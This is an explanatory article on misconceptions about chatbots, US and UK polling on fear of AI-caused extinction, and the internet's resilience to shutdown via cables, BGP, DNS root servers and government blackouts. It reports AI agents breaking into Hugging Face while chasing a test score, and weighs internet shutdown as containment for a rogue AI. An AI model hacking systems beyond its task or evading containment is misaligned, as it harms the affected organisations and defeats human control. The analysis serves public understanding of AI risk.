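The phrase "just autocomplete" is partly correct, because a language model does produce one token at a time. The 28% who gave the correct answer in Searchlight's survey agreed with much the same description. Someone can therefore answer the survey question correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from that description.

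People who think a chatbot can't hurt anybody usually reason that it only predicts words, as a harmless phone keyboard does. But the effect of a predicted word depends on what receives it. In a chat window, a command to delete a folder is text on a screen. If the model is part of an agent, the program around it runs the command and deletes the folder. Lin points out that an agent's loop can steer a series of decisions while every step remains next-token prediction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models, so they were predicting tokens throughout.

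Thinking of a chatbot as "just autocomplete" therefore tends to make people expect too little harm. Lin thinks that treating models as parrots understates the risks from unreliability, misuse and the scale of their use, none of which requires the machine to have a mind. The readers who told Platformer they had no need to worry about a program without intentions made this mistake.

The best-known version of this idea is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together by probability. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper that warned about the harms of large models. Timnit Gebru, who thought OpenAI had underplayed the Hugging Face break-in, co-wrote the paper. Lin objects to people who repeat the phrase and leave out the warning.

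### "It thinks like a human"

This belief also has some basis. Models apply what they have learned to problems they haven't seen and work through them in several steps, which Lin calls functional understanding. They also talk about themselves in the first person, partly because developers train them to be reassuring. People then infer that there is someone inside the model, with stable beliefs, wishes and feelings.

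This can raise or lower a person's sense of danger, but the larger problem is that it makes people look for danger in the wrong place. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether it would ever harm anyone, and it warmly replies that it never would. That answer would be mildly reassuring from a new colleague, but from a chatbot it mainly shows how the company trained it to answer such questions. It is poor evidence of what the same model would do with hacking tools and a test score to maximize. A creepy reply is equally poor evidence of a threat, but the novices who thought a chatbot's nonsense was deliberate became more afraid of AI in general.

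Lin also sees a political drawback to treating models as something close to persons. If people do this, they will debate whether models deserve rights and spend less time on things that somebody could inspect and change, such as the training data, the goals set in training and the tools a model can access.

Lin firmly holds that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions. Not everyone would go that far, but the argument about danger doesn't depend on whether Lin is right. "The agents were trying to get a high score" is a good description of the Hugging Face attack because it helps predict what they would do next. Lin accepts such words when the writer makes their purpose clear.

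The two misconceptions can lead to the same conclusion. Anyone who believes that only a human-like mind could be dangerous will conclude that a chatbot is safe once they learn it doesn't have one. Lin derives all this from how the systems work and didn't measure anyone's fear, so how often people reason in these ways is unknown.

### How people draw the internet

A multiple-choice survey can reveal only the beliefs its designers thought of. To get around this, some researchers ask people to draw how a technology works while talking it through. Drawing exposes gaps that a quick answer hides, since people usually think they understand everyday things better than they do (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth).

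*My Data Just Goes Everywhere* (2015) is the study of this kind most relevant to the internet. Kang, Dabbish and colleagues interviewed 28 people and compared lay people with those who had a background in computer science or a similar field. The lay people had simpler mental models and tended to see the internet as a single service or hub. Their models left out layers of the network that the technical people knew about, and the organizations in between, such as the internet providers that carry the traffic.

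Kang and colleagues also asked about privacy, and found that people with more detailed models of the internet saw more threats than people with simple ones. That makes sense, because someone who has drawn an internet provider between the house and the website has also drawn a company that might be looking at the traffic. But people with technical backgrounds did no more than others to protect themselves, even though they knew of more things that could go wrong.

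The result comes from only 28 people and could easily have been different. The technical people no doubt differed from the others in more than their idea of the internet. The threats were to privacy, and knowing about the network might affect fears about AI quite differently.

*It's Just Everywhere Now*, a 2021 study by Brodsky, Lodhi and colleagues, examined how middle-school and college students, who have grown up with the internet, picture it. In an earlier study, by Zhang in 2008, undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of the equipment underneath, according to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*. Searchlight's respondents also had roughly an information resource in mind when they chose the database.

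People who draw a hub may see no contradiction in also thinking their data goes "everywhere", a word that appears in the titles of both drawing studies. They can follow their data as far as the hub, but after that it could be anywhere.

More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study chatbots in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They interviewed 21 people who had used chatbots before. Each participant went through the steps of booking a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and once with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. Participants stopped just before the booking went through, looked at a screenshot of a successful one, then drew where their information had gone.

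Wang and colleagues sorted the drawings into four mental models, which differ in the role they give the chatbot. In one, the chatbot simply represents the company that owns it. The drawings for ChatGPT were simpler and more alike than the ones for Gemini, and people trusted ChatGPT more and had fewer concerns about it. This is a little surprising, because the ChatGPT booking involved a second company, and people usually trust a service more when one company runs all of it.

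This study asked people to trace personal data through a product rather than explain the internet, so it did not repeat the 2015 study. Both studies are small, and neither shows causation. In both, people with a simpler picture of the system had fewer worries about it, perhaps because they pictured fewer places where something could go wrong.

### The centralized mindset

One explanation for all those hubs is the *centralized mindset*, a general tendency to assume that any complex system has one controller and one cause. The term comes from Mitchel Resnick of the MIT Media Lab, whose favorite example is a flock of birds. Each bird reacts to the ones near it, and the one in front just happens to be there, but most people assume it is leading.

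For the study in Resnick's *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*, about a dozen high-school students came to MIT for several sessions with StarLogo, a program for simulating thousands of simple creatures at once. Two of them, whom Resnick calls Ari and Fadhil, were taking driving lessons and decided to simulate a highway. They gave every car three rules: slow down if another car is close ahead, speed up to the speed limit if not, and slow down on detecting a radar trap. A traffic jam formed behind the trap, as they expected.

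Then they took the trap away. Fadhil predicted that the cars would spread out and drive at a constant speed, and other students who saw the program agreed. When they ran it, jams formed anyway. The cars had started at uneven distances, so some had to brake for the car in front, the cars behind them had to brake too, and the jam moved backward while the cars moved forward. The students were shocked. One said, "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there." They were sure that a jam needed what Resnick calls a seed, such as an accident or a broken bridge, and that it had to come from outside the traffic.

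A dozen volunteers are too few to show how common this way of thinking is, and Resnick worked alongside them rather than running a controlled test. A later essay, *New styles of thinking for the era of organic networks* (Resnick, 2004), argues that the mindset affects nearly everyone, and that until recently even scientists thought that flocks had leaders. It also presents the internet as a clear example of a decentralized system, because people can add computers and new functions to it without asking any central authority.

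A lecture slide in computer scientist José Vidal's *Using Robocup to Teach Multiagent Systems and the Distributed Mindset* lists "The web is down" as a centralized explanation, next to blaming the CEO for whatever a company does. The phrase is a nice example but weak evidence of how people picture the internet, since most people who say it probably mean that their own connection has failed.

Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but headlines described them as a single AI that broke out. The headlines may simply have used "AI" as a collective noun, but a reader would naturally picture one machine with one plan.

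### From a hub to an off switch

Suppose someone draws the internet as ten devices, each connected only to a central hub. Every message passes through the hub, so if it is removed, no two devices can communicate. Now suppose the ten devices form a ring, each connected to its two neighbors. If any one device is removed, the other nine can still reach one another because messages can travel the other way around. Someone who pictures the internet as a hub would reasonably expect it to have an off switch, unlike someone who pictures a ring.

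The link between how people draw the internet and whether they think it has an off switch is an inference. Kang and colleagues asked people about privacy, Wang and colleagues asked about personal data, and Resnick's students simulated traffic. None of the participants had to say how they would shut the internet down. People don't always work out what their own pictures imply, and a blob in the middle of a page may just mean that the person didn't know what to put there. Engineers similarly draw the internet as a cloud when its details don't matter to the diagram.

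Researchers could easily test this inference by asking people to draw the internet and then cross out whatever they would have to destroy to stop it. The inference holds if people who draw a hub cross it out, while people who draw a network hesitate or cross out half the drawing.

The same drawing of a central hub would describe a chatbot better than it describes the internet. Someone who draws OpenAI in the middle, with a line to every user, is roughly right about who controls the service, because OpenAI alone decides whether to offer ChatGPT. The drawing is wrong about the equipment, which is spread across many buildings.

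## What people say they fear, and what polls can show

Pollsters asked Americans several times in 2026 whether AI could destroy or endanger humanity, and the share who seemed worried ranged from 27% to 73%. The low figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll by an online magazine in early June. The high figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. The Hugging Face break-in happened in between, but most of the difference is probably because the pollsters asked different questions.

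### The polls of September and October 2026

The September polls followed an unusual week of news. A researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea, as Landymore recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

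On September 13–15, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports described the combined 63% as about two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

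The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline is too strong for these answers, since someone who calls a risk moderate may not be frightened. In the spring, the polling firm YouGov (2026) let 1,099 people pick any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. Of the respondents, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% picked "scared".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. It also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

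In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When Quinnipiac made people choose between two worries, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

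Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. In the poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers.

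In the Public First survey, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, compared with 60% of Trump voters. But the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data points out that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare because most surveys give only a snapshot. Since 2023, however, YouGov has repeatedly asked the same question about how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

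| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

The series began with YouGov (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults. Later samples were much smaller, such as the 1,989 people in YouGov's November 2023 survey. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the lowest level of concern in the series, and YouGov (2025) reports that concern then rose again.

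A survey of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so small changes mean little. To compare two surveys, statisticians combine their margins:

margin for the difference ≈ √(m₁² + m₂²).

If each poll has a margin of error of four points, the margin for the difference between two polls is about 5.7 points. The nine-point rise between late 2024 and spring 2026 is therefore probably real, while the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 could easily be chance. Overall concern about extinction was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, although AI had become far more capable.

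Gallup found a similar dip in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Perhaps the first shock of ChatGPT wore off before new worries arose, but neither firm's data can confirm that.

The stable total also hid a change among liberals that became visible in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, 44% were concerned, almost unchanged from 45% earlier. The overall share must have risen too, unless concern fell sharply among moderates.

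This political gap looks fairly new. Travis M., who measured 16 worries about AI for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. A model that included demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Less than a year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

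### Why the numbers differ

These are some of the answers that headlines might summarize as "Americans fear AI will wipe us out":

| What people agreed with in 2026 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Public First, September |
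| Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov, April |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, June |
| Very concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 18% | YouGov, April |
| Almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% | Public First, September |

The word "concerned" mixes how likely people think something is with how bad it would be. A parent may be very concerned about a child drowning while knowing it almost certainly won't happen. One person might be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, and another only somewhat concerned about a 20% chance. The wording "could potentially threaten" makes a statement even easier to agree with, because a threat to survival need not end in extinction.

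In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked people how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. An act of God was considered at least somewhat likely to end humanity by 62%, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were almost equal, at 44% and 46%, though they didn't necessarily represent the same people.

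Answers about what is "likely" are no more reliable. In 2023, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, far more than The Argument's 27%. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes an October 2025 survey in which a majority thought so. In that survey, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements. Both could be true, since something less intelligent than people could still kill them, but they are an odd combination to believe firmly. Some respondents were probably just agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

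Naming a cause also makes people more worried. Early in YouGov's April 2023 survey, before it mentioned any causes, 43% of people said they were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, because any reason to worry about nuclear extinction is also a reason to worry about extinction. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a general one that includes it. The same thing may happen with technology. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI in April 2026, though the difference could be chance.

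A quarter of Americans in the April 2023 survey were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. One in ten expressed concern about all nine catastrophes in the survey, so some people evidently express concern about any catastrophe a pollster names. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

People also answer differently when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, and fewer picked AI than any of these. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI ending the human race.

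The answer options also affect results on milder questions. Gallup's respondents could choose "equal amounts of harm and good", and 52% did, while 39% chose more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac reports only the two sides and people with no opinion, with 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good. Quinnipiac also asked about people's day-to-day lives, while Gallup asked about society, so the lack of a middle option doesn't explain the whole difference. When Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered the option to slow down, which 47% chose, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

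Other suspected effects turned out to be small. In its first 2023 survey, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" before it asked about extinction. Critics thought these questions would frighten people. A week later, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the letter to the end and let people answer that AI couldn't possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%. YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning and 60% with both the warning and a reply from the letter's critics.

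The effect of recent news is harder to measure. Quinnipiac asked about human survival after weeks of warnings about rogue agents, which probably raised the 73% figure. But its figures for harm and good in daily life had hardly changed since March. People seem able to become more worried about humanity without changing what they expect in their own daily lives.

### What worries people more

In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov found that 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Far more were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (63%), political propaganda (56%), privacy (54%) and the replacement of human jobs (45%).

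More surprisingly, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". Most people were probably thinking of something ordinary, such as software rejecting a job application that nobody has read. But the phrase sounds close to what AI researchers call loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reported how people expect AI to affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It surveyed a randomly sampled panel, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers. Of those surveyed, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment, while 57% expected it to help medical research. None of the areas was loss of control or extinction.

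### Many expect extinction, few rank it

The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% held the first view without naming AI as a top issue. Those three numbers are enough to fill in the rest:

| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue | Total |
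|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity ranked it as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). After allowing for rounding, the two groups may not differ at all. Most of the voters who ranked AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs.

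The staff of The Argument think the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. If the comparison holds, opinion about AI could change very quickly. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change it.

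Many of the 27% may also have no settled opinion and have made up an answer when asked. The Annenberg data allow a partial test, because 1,241 people took both the winter and summer surveys. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66. People's general opinions of AI were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own habits, and improvised answers would have varied more. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, so it is unknown whether beliefs about it are equally stable. They may not be, since they barely affect people's priorities.

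A less dramatic explanation is that voters could name only two issues. Someone who struggles to pay the rent can expect a catastrophe and still put the cost of living first, especially if the catastrophe seems far off. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% thought this about the next ten years. This explains why so few people name AI, but not why those who expect extinction name it hardly more often than the rest.

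Feeling helpless might explain that. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press about *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so even a frightened voter may see no reason to base their vote on it. Beliefs about whether anyone can stop AI could then matter to politics as much as beliefs about the danger, because voters have a reason to put other issues first if they think AI is unstoppable or if they think an engineer can unplug it.

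I don't think this supports the magazine's headline that a quarter of voters "don't care", because voters can still care about an issue they rank third or fourth. The poll also predates the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date.

### Other countries and experts

Americans worry more about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of respondents in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. The question was about everyday use, so it doesn't measure how many South Koreans expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

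British polling on human extinction goes back further. In 2016, 5% of respondents picked robots or AI when they could choose up to three likely causes. The figure changed little for six years, then rose by ten points in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, according to YouGov (2023). The title of YouGov's September 2026 article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that worry has kept growing.

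AI experts are generally more hopeful than the public, but many take the risk of extinction seriously. In a Pew report from April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The best-known figures on extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

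A researcher with that estimate could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" and tell The Argument that extinction was not likely, and so would count toward the 73% but not the 27%.

Experts are also sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a version of the question that specified the cause of the disaster as people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was higher, at 10%, although the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. YouGov found the same error among the public.

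### How people think the harm would happen

Pollsters rarely ask how AI would cause harm. Quinnipiac came closest by asking people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, but an event can involve both. OpenAI's carelessness and its agents' behavior both contributed to the Hugging Face incident, so someone worried about a repeat could reasonably have chosen either answer.

Letting people talk freely gives a better idea of what they picture. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations with people in the United Kingdom. Of those interviewed, 32% raised misuse and online harms, a category that covers fraud, scams, crime and deepfakes, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. One man aged 55 or over talked about the manipulation of social media and news, then concluded, "It will all end in chaos." Without that context, a reader could mistake his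 conclusion for a fear of killer robots.

Pollsters report even less about whether people think a dangerous AI could be stopped. The 8 in 10 Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control may include some who think this is as easy as installing an off switch and others who fear it is already too late. To tell them apart, pollsters would have to ask what they think the government could do.

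## What it would take to turn off the internet

If a dangerous AI had spread to computers in many countries, a government might consider turning off the internet to contain it. Nobody has turned off the whole internet, but governments have disconnected entire countries, and engineers' mistakes have cut billions of people off from services they use every day. These outages provide good evidence about which systems stop working and which keep running.

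Traffic depends on four layers, and someone can interrupt it at any of them:

| Layer | Who controls it | What stops if part of it fails | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables and exchange points | Mostly telecom and technology companies | Places that have no other connection | Traffic that can go another way |
| Routes between networks (BGP) | Each network controls its own | Networks whose routes disappear | All other networks |
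| Names (DNS) | 12 organizations at the top, many thousands below | Lookups of the affected names | Stored answers, and connections by numerical address |
| Large cloud and content networks | A few companies | Websites and apps that rely on the company | Routing, and services hosted elsewhere |

### Cables and exchange points

Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents, according to TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks them. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 607 cable systems in service and another 102 planned. TeleGeography's map (2026) shows 1,893 landing stations where they come ashore. Private companies own most of the cables. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now invest heavily in new ones, and a handful of such companies use 74% of the world's international capacity.

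Undersea cables break about four times a week, usually by accident, such as when a ship drags its anchor across one. A repair ship hooks the damaged cable, lifts both ends and splices in a new piece. Most people never notice, because traffic moves to other cables during the repair. But when a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's cable, the country's cash machines stopped working.

Fourteen cable systems cross the Atlantic. If somebody cut all of them, data could still go from New York to London through Asia, but those routes would be badly overloaded. Satellites couldn't make up the difference, since TeleGeography estimates that sending data by cable is 2,800 times cheaper.

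On land, many networks connect their equipment and swap traffic in buildings called exchange points. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites counts of these that range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500. A few, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and São Paulo, carry far more traffic than most. Vermeer also cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. That estimate is somewhat doubtful, because nobody can measure all internet traffic and much of it moves over private links.

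### Routes between networks

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Suppose a university connects to the internet through two providers and announces its block of addresses to both. Each provider adds itself to the path and passes the announcement to neighboring networks, which do the same, until routers all over the world have stored at least one route to the university.

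A university might connect to the internet through two providers, North and South. If North fails, its neighbors withdraw the route that ran through it. Each router that receives the withdrawal switches to the best remaining route it has stored, which leads through South. Only a router with no alternative passes the withdrawal on. If the university loses both providers, the rest of the internet can't reach it, but its own computers keep running and can still reach one another.

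*BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review by APNIC, the registry that assigns internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counted 77,900 networks using IPv4, the older and more common type of address, in January 2026. About 11,400 of them carried traffic for other networks. Including networks that use the newer type of address, APNIC (2025) counted 83,739 on one day in May 2025. Each network has a slightly different set of routes, so there is no master list of routes that somebody could delete.

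The system depends heavily on trust. Root Server Operators' *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025) describes how, on June 20, 2025, a network in Kazakhstan falsely announced that it could reach the addresses of several of the servers at the top of the DNS. A neighboring network in Uzbekistan accepted the announcement. For about an hour and a half, some computers in the region sent their queries to the wrong machines, but computers elsewhere weren't affected.

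The failure of a very large network does more harm. CenturyLink ran one of the few backbones that can reach the entire internet without paying anyone else to carry its traffic. In August 2020 a faulty filtering rule disrupted it for several hours. When customers tried to move to other providers, CenturyLink's routers kept announcing the customers' old routes, which attracted traffic the routers couldn't deliver. Although this was a very bad outage by the industry's standards, Cloudflare estimated that worldwide traffic fell by only 3.5%.

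### The nuclear war story

Many people explain this toughness by saying that the American military built the internet to survive a nuclear war. The story goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who in the early 1960s worked on a telephone and data network that could keep operating after a Soviet attack. Baran proposed a mesh with no center that would cut each message into blocks and route each block separately around the damage, but nobody built it.

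The ARPANET, which led to the internet, began in 1969 with money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bob Taylor, who started the project, had three terminals in one office, each connected to a different computer and each with its own commands. He wanted a single network that would let researchers share such machines. Charles Herzfeld, the agency's director when it approved the project, later denied that the purpose was to survive a nuclear attack. The network's designers learned of Baran's work only after planning had begun. They also drew on the work of Donald Davies, a British scientist who had independently come up with much the same method and called the blocks "packets".

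The story has some basis, though. Stephen Lukasik, who ran the agency in the early 1970s and approved much of the spending, wrote in 2011 that military command and control under nuclear threat was among the reasons for paying for it. The engineers who designed the protocols for joining separate networks into an internet also ranked surviving the loss of some networks near the top of their goals. The design does tolerate damage, but people who tell the story are wrong to conclude that every part of today's internet does, because nobody planned for thousands of websites relying on the same company.

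### The 13 root servers

When a phone needs the address of example.org, it queries a computer called a resolver, usually one that its internet provider runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server to find the servers for .org, then a .org server to find the servers for example.org, and finally one of those servers to get the address. It stores each answer for next time.

Root servers sound like the center of the internet, and supposedly there are only 13. In February 2012, someone writing in the name of the hacking group Anonymous announced a plan to "shut the Internet down" on March 31 by flooding all 13 with traffic. Route Fifty's *Anonymous' 'Global Blackout'* (2012) quoted a security expert who said he would be "shocked if there were no outages". Robert Graham disagreed in Errata Security's *No, #Anonymous can't DDoS the root DNS servers* (2012), pointing out that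 the attack was such an obvious idea that defenders had spent years preparing for it. The day passed without a blackout, and on April 2 Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT, explained why in *Anonymous threatened to make Internet Blackout 31 March 2012* (2012).

The 13 root servers have one name each, lettered A to M, but they run on many more than 13 machines. Make Tech Easier explains that the number 13 comes from a 1980s limit on how much data fits in one packet. Twelve organizations run the servers, and each server has copies on many computers in different places that share one address. BGP, the internet's routing protocol, directs a query to a nearby copy. Root Server Operators (2026) counted 2,016 copies on March 24, 2026.

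The root server operators also differ from one another on purpose. According to the Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026), they include a university, a government agency and nonprofits, and between them they use at least three operating systems and four programs for answering queries. A bug in one program would not take down the servers running the others.

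Attackers have tried several times to take down the DNS root servers. Xu's *DDoS Attack Has Varying Impacts on DNS Root Servers* describes how they flooded all 13 in June 2016. On December 23, 2025, they hit ten of the 13 with more than a terabit of data per second. Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that some servers failed to answer some queries, but the attack ended within ten minutes, before the operators took any countermeasures, and they know of no errors that ordinary users saw.

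Ten minutes is a short time, and stored answers would have covered most of it anyway. Root Server Operators' *FAQ* puts the share of lookups that need to contact the root at less than 1%, because resolvers may reuse what it tells them for up to two days. A longer outage would be different. If a resolver's stored root answers were of random ages, the share that had expired after t hours would be

share expired ≈ t / 48,

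which is a quarter after 12 hours and half after a day. Some resolvers throw answers away sooner, so Vermeer's estimate that most lookups would fail after a day seems about right. Network administrators could delay this by loading their own copy of the root's short list, which is public.

The myth is right that knocking out the DNS root for several days would do enormous damage, but someone would have to keep about 2,000 sites offline the whole time.

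### The seven keys

The DNS's other famous weak point is a set of keys. In WNYC Studios' *So Many Keys*, the journalist James Ball describes seven people around the world with a master key to the internet "that could switch it off or restart it". Business Insider's *The Internet Is Actually Controlled By 14 People* counts seven holders and seven backups, and Finextra's *Seven Smartcard Keys To The Internet* links the cards to talk of a "kill switch".

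Some people do hold a real "key to the internet." One holder explains in LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key* that it opens a safe containing a smart card. The card helps to turn on a device that holds a secret number. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, uses this number to make digital signatures. Resolvers use the signatures to check that answers from the root are genuine and unaltered.

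ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) traces the number seven to three groups of seven volunteers, with each group doing a different job. About 50 people help look after the key. ICANN uses it at ceremonies held every three months, and at least a dozen people must attend each one. ICANN keeps the key at two duplicate sites, in Los Angeles and Culpeper, Virginia. At either site, three of the seven cardholders are enough to operate the device, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). They sit in a room with auditors while the event is livestreamed.

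Neither the volunteers nor their cards can turn anything off. If ICANN lost the key completely, existing signatures would keep working until they expired. Resolvers that check signatures would then start rejecting answers from the root, a serious failure for their users. Resolvers that don't check would be unaffected, and operators of the others could turn off checking until ICANN made a new key.

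ICANN replaced the key on October 11, 2026. Four days later, it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Hardly anyone outside the industry seems to have noticed the change to the internet's "master key".

### How governments cut off a country

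Governments can shut down the internet within their own borders, and some have done it repeatedly. Egypt's 2011 shutdown is the classic case because outsiders could watch it happen in the BGP routes.

Protests against Egypt's President Mubarak began on January 25. The authorities blocked Twitter and then Facebook. Shortly after midnight on January 28, the routes to the country's networks began to disappear. Renesys, a company that monitored routing, saw the state-owned Telecom Egypt go first, at 12:12 a.m., followed by Raya a minute later, Link Egypt at 12:17, Etisalat Misr at 12:19 and Internet Egypt at 12:25. An automatic switch would have removed them all at once, so the gaps suggested to Renesys that someone was phoning the companies one after another. Vodafone, which also operated in Egypt, said that the law allowed the authorities to order the shutdown and that it had to comply.

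In total, about 3,500 routes disappeared. One provider, Noor, stayed online for three more days, perhaps because its customers included the stock exchange. Some Egyptians used old modems to dial internet providers in other countries. Cables that cross Egypt between Europe and Asia continued to carry other countries' traffic. On February 2 the companies announced their routes again, and Egypt was back online within about half an hour. The government fell nine days later.

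Egypt's example alarmed people in the United States, where critics had already nicknamed a 2010 Senate bill the "internet kill switch".

Iran's shutdown in January 2026 was technically more refined. Protests over the collapse of the currency had been spreading since late December. On January 8 Iranian networks withdrew nearly all their routes for IPv6, the newer type of internet address, and by that evening Cloudflare was recording almost no traffic from the country. But most of the older IPv4 routes stayed up, so Iran still appeared connected while equipment at its borders discarded the traffic. This method lets a government keep officials and approved organizations online while cutting off everyone else.

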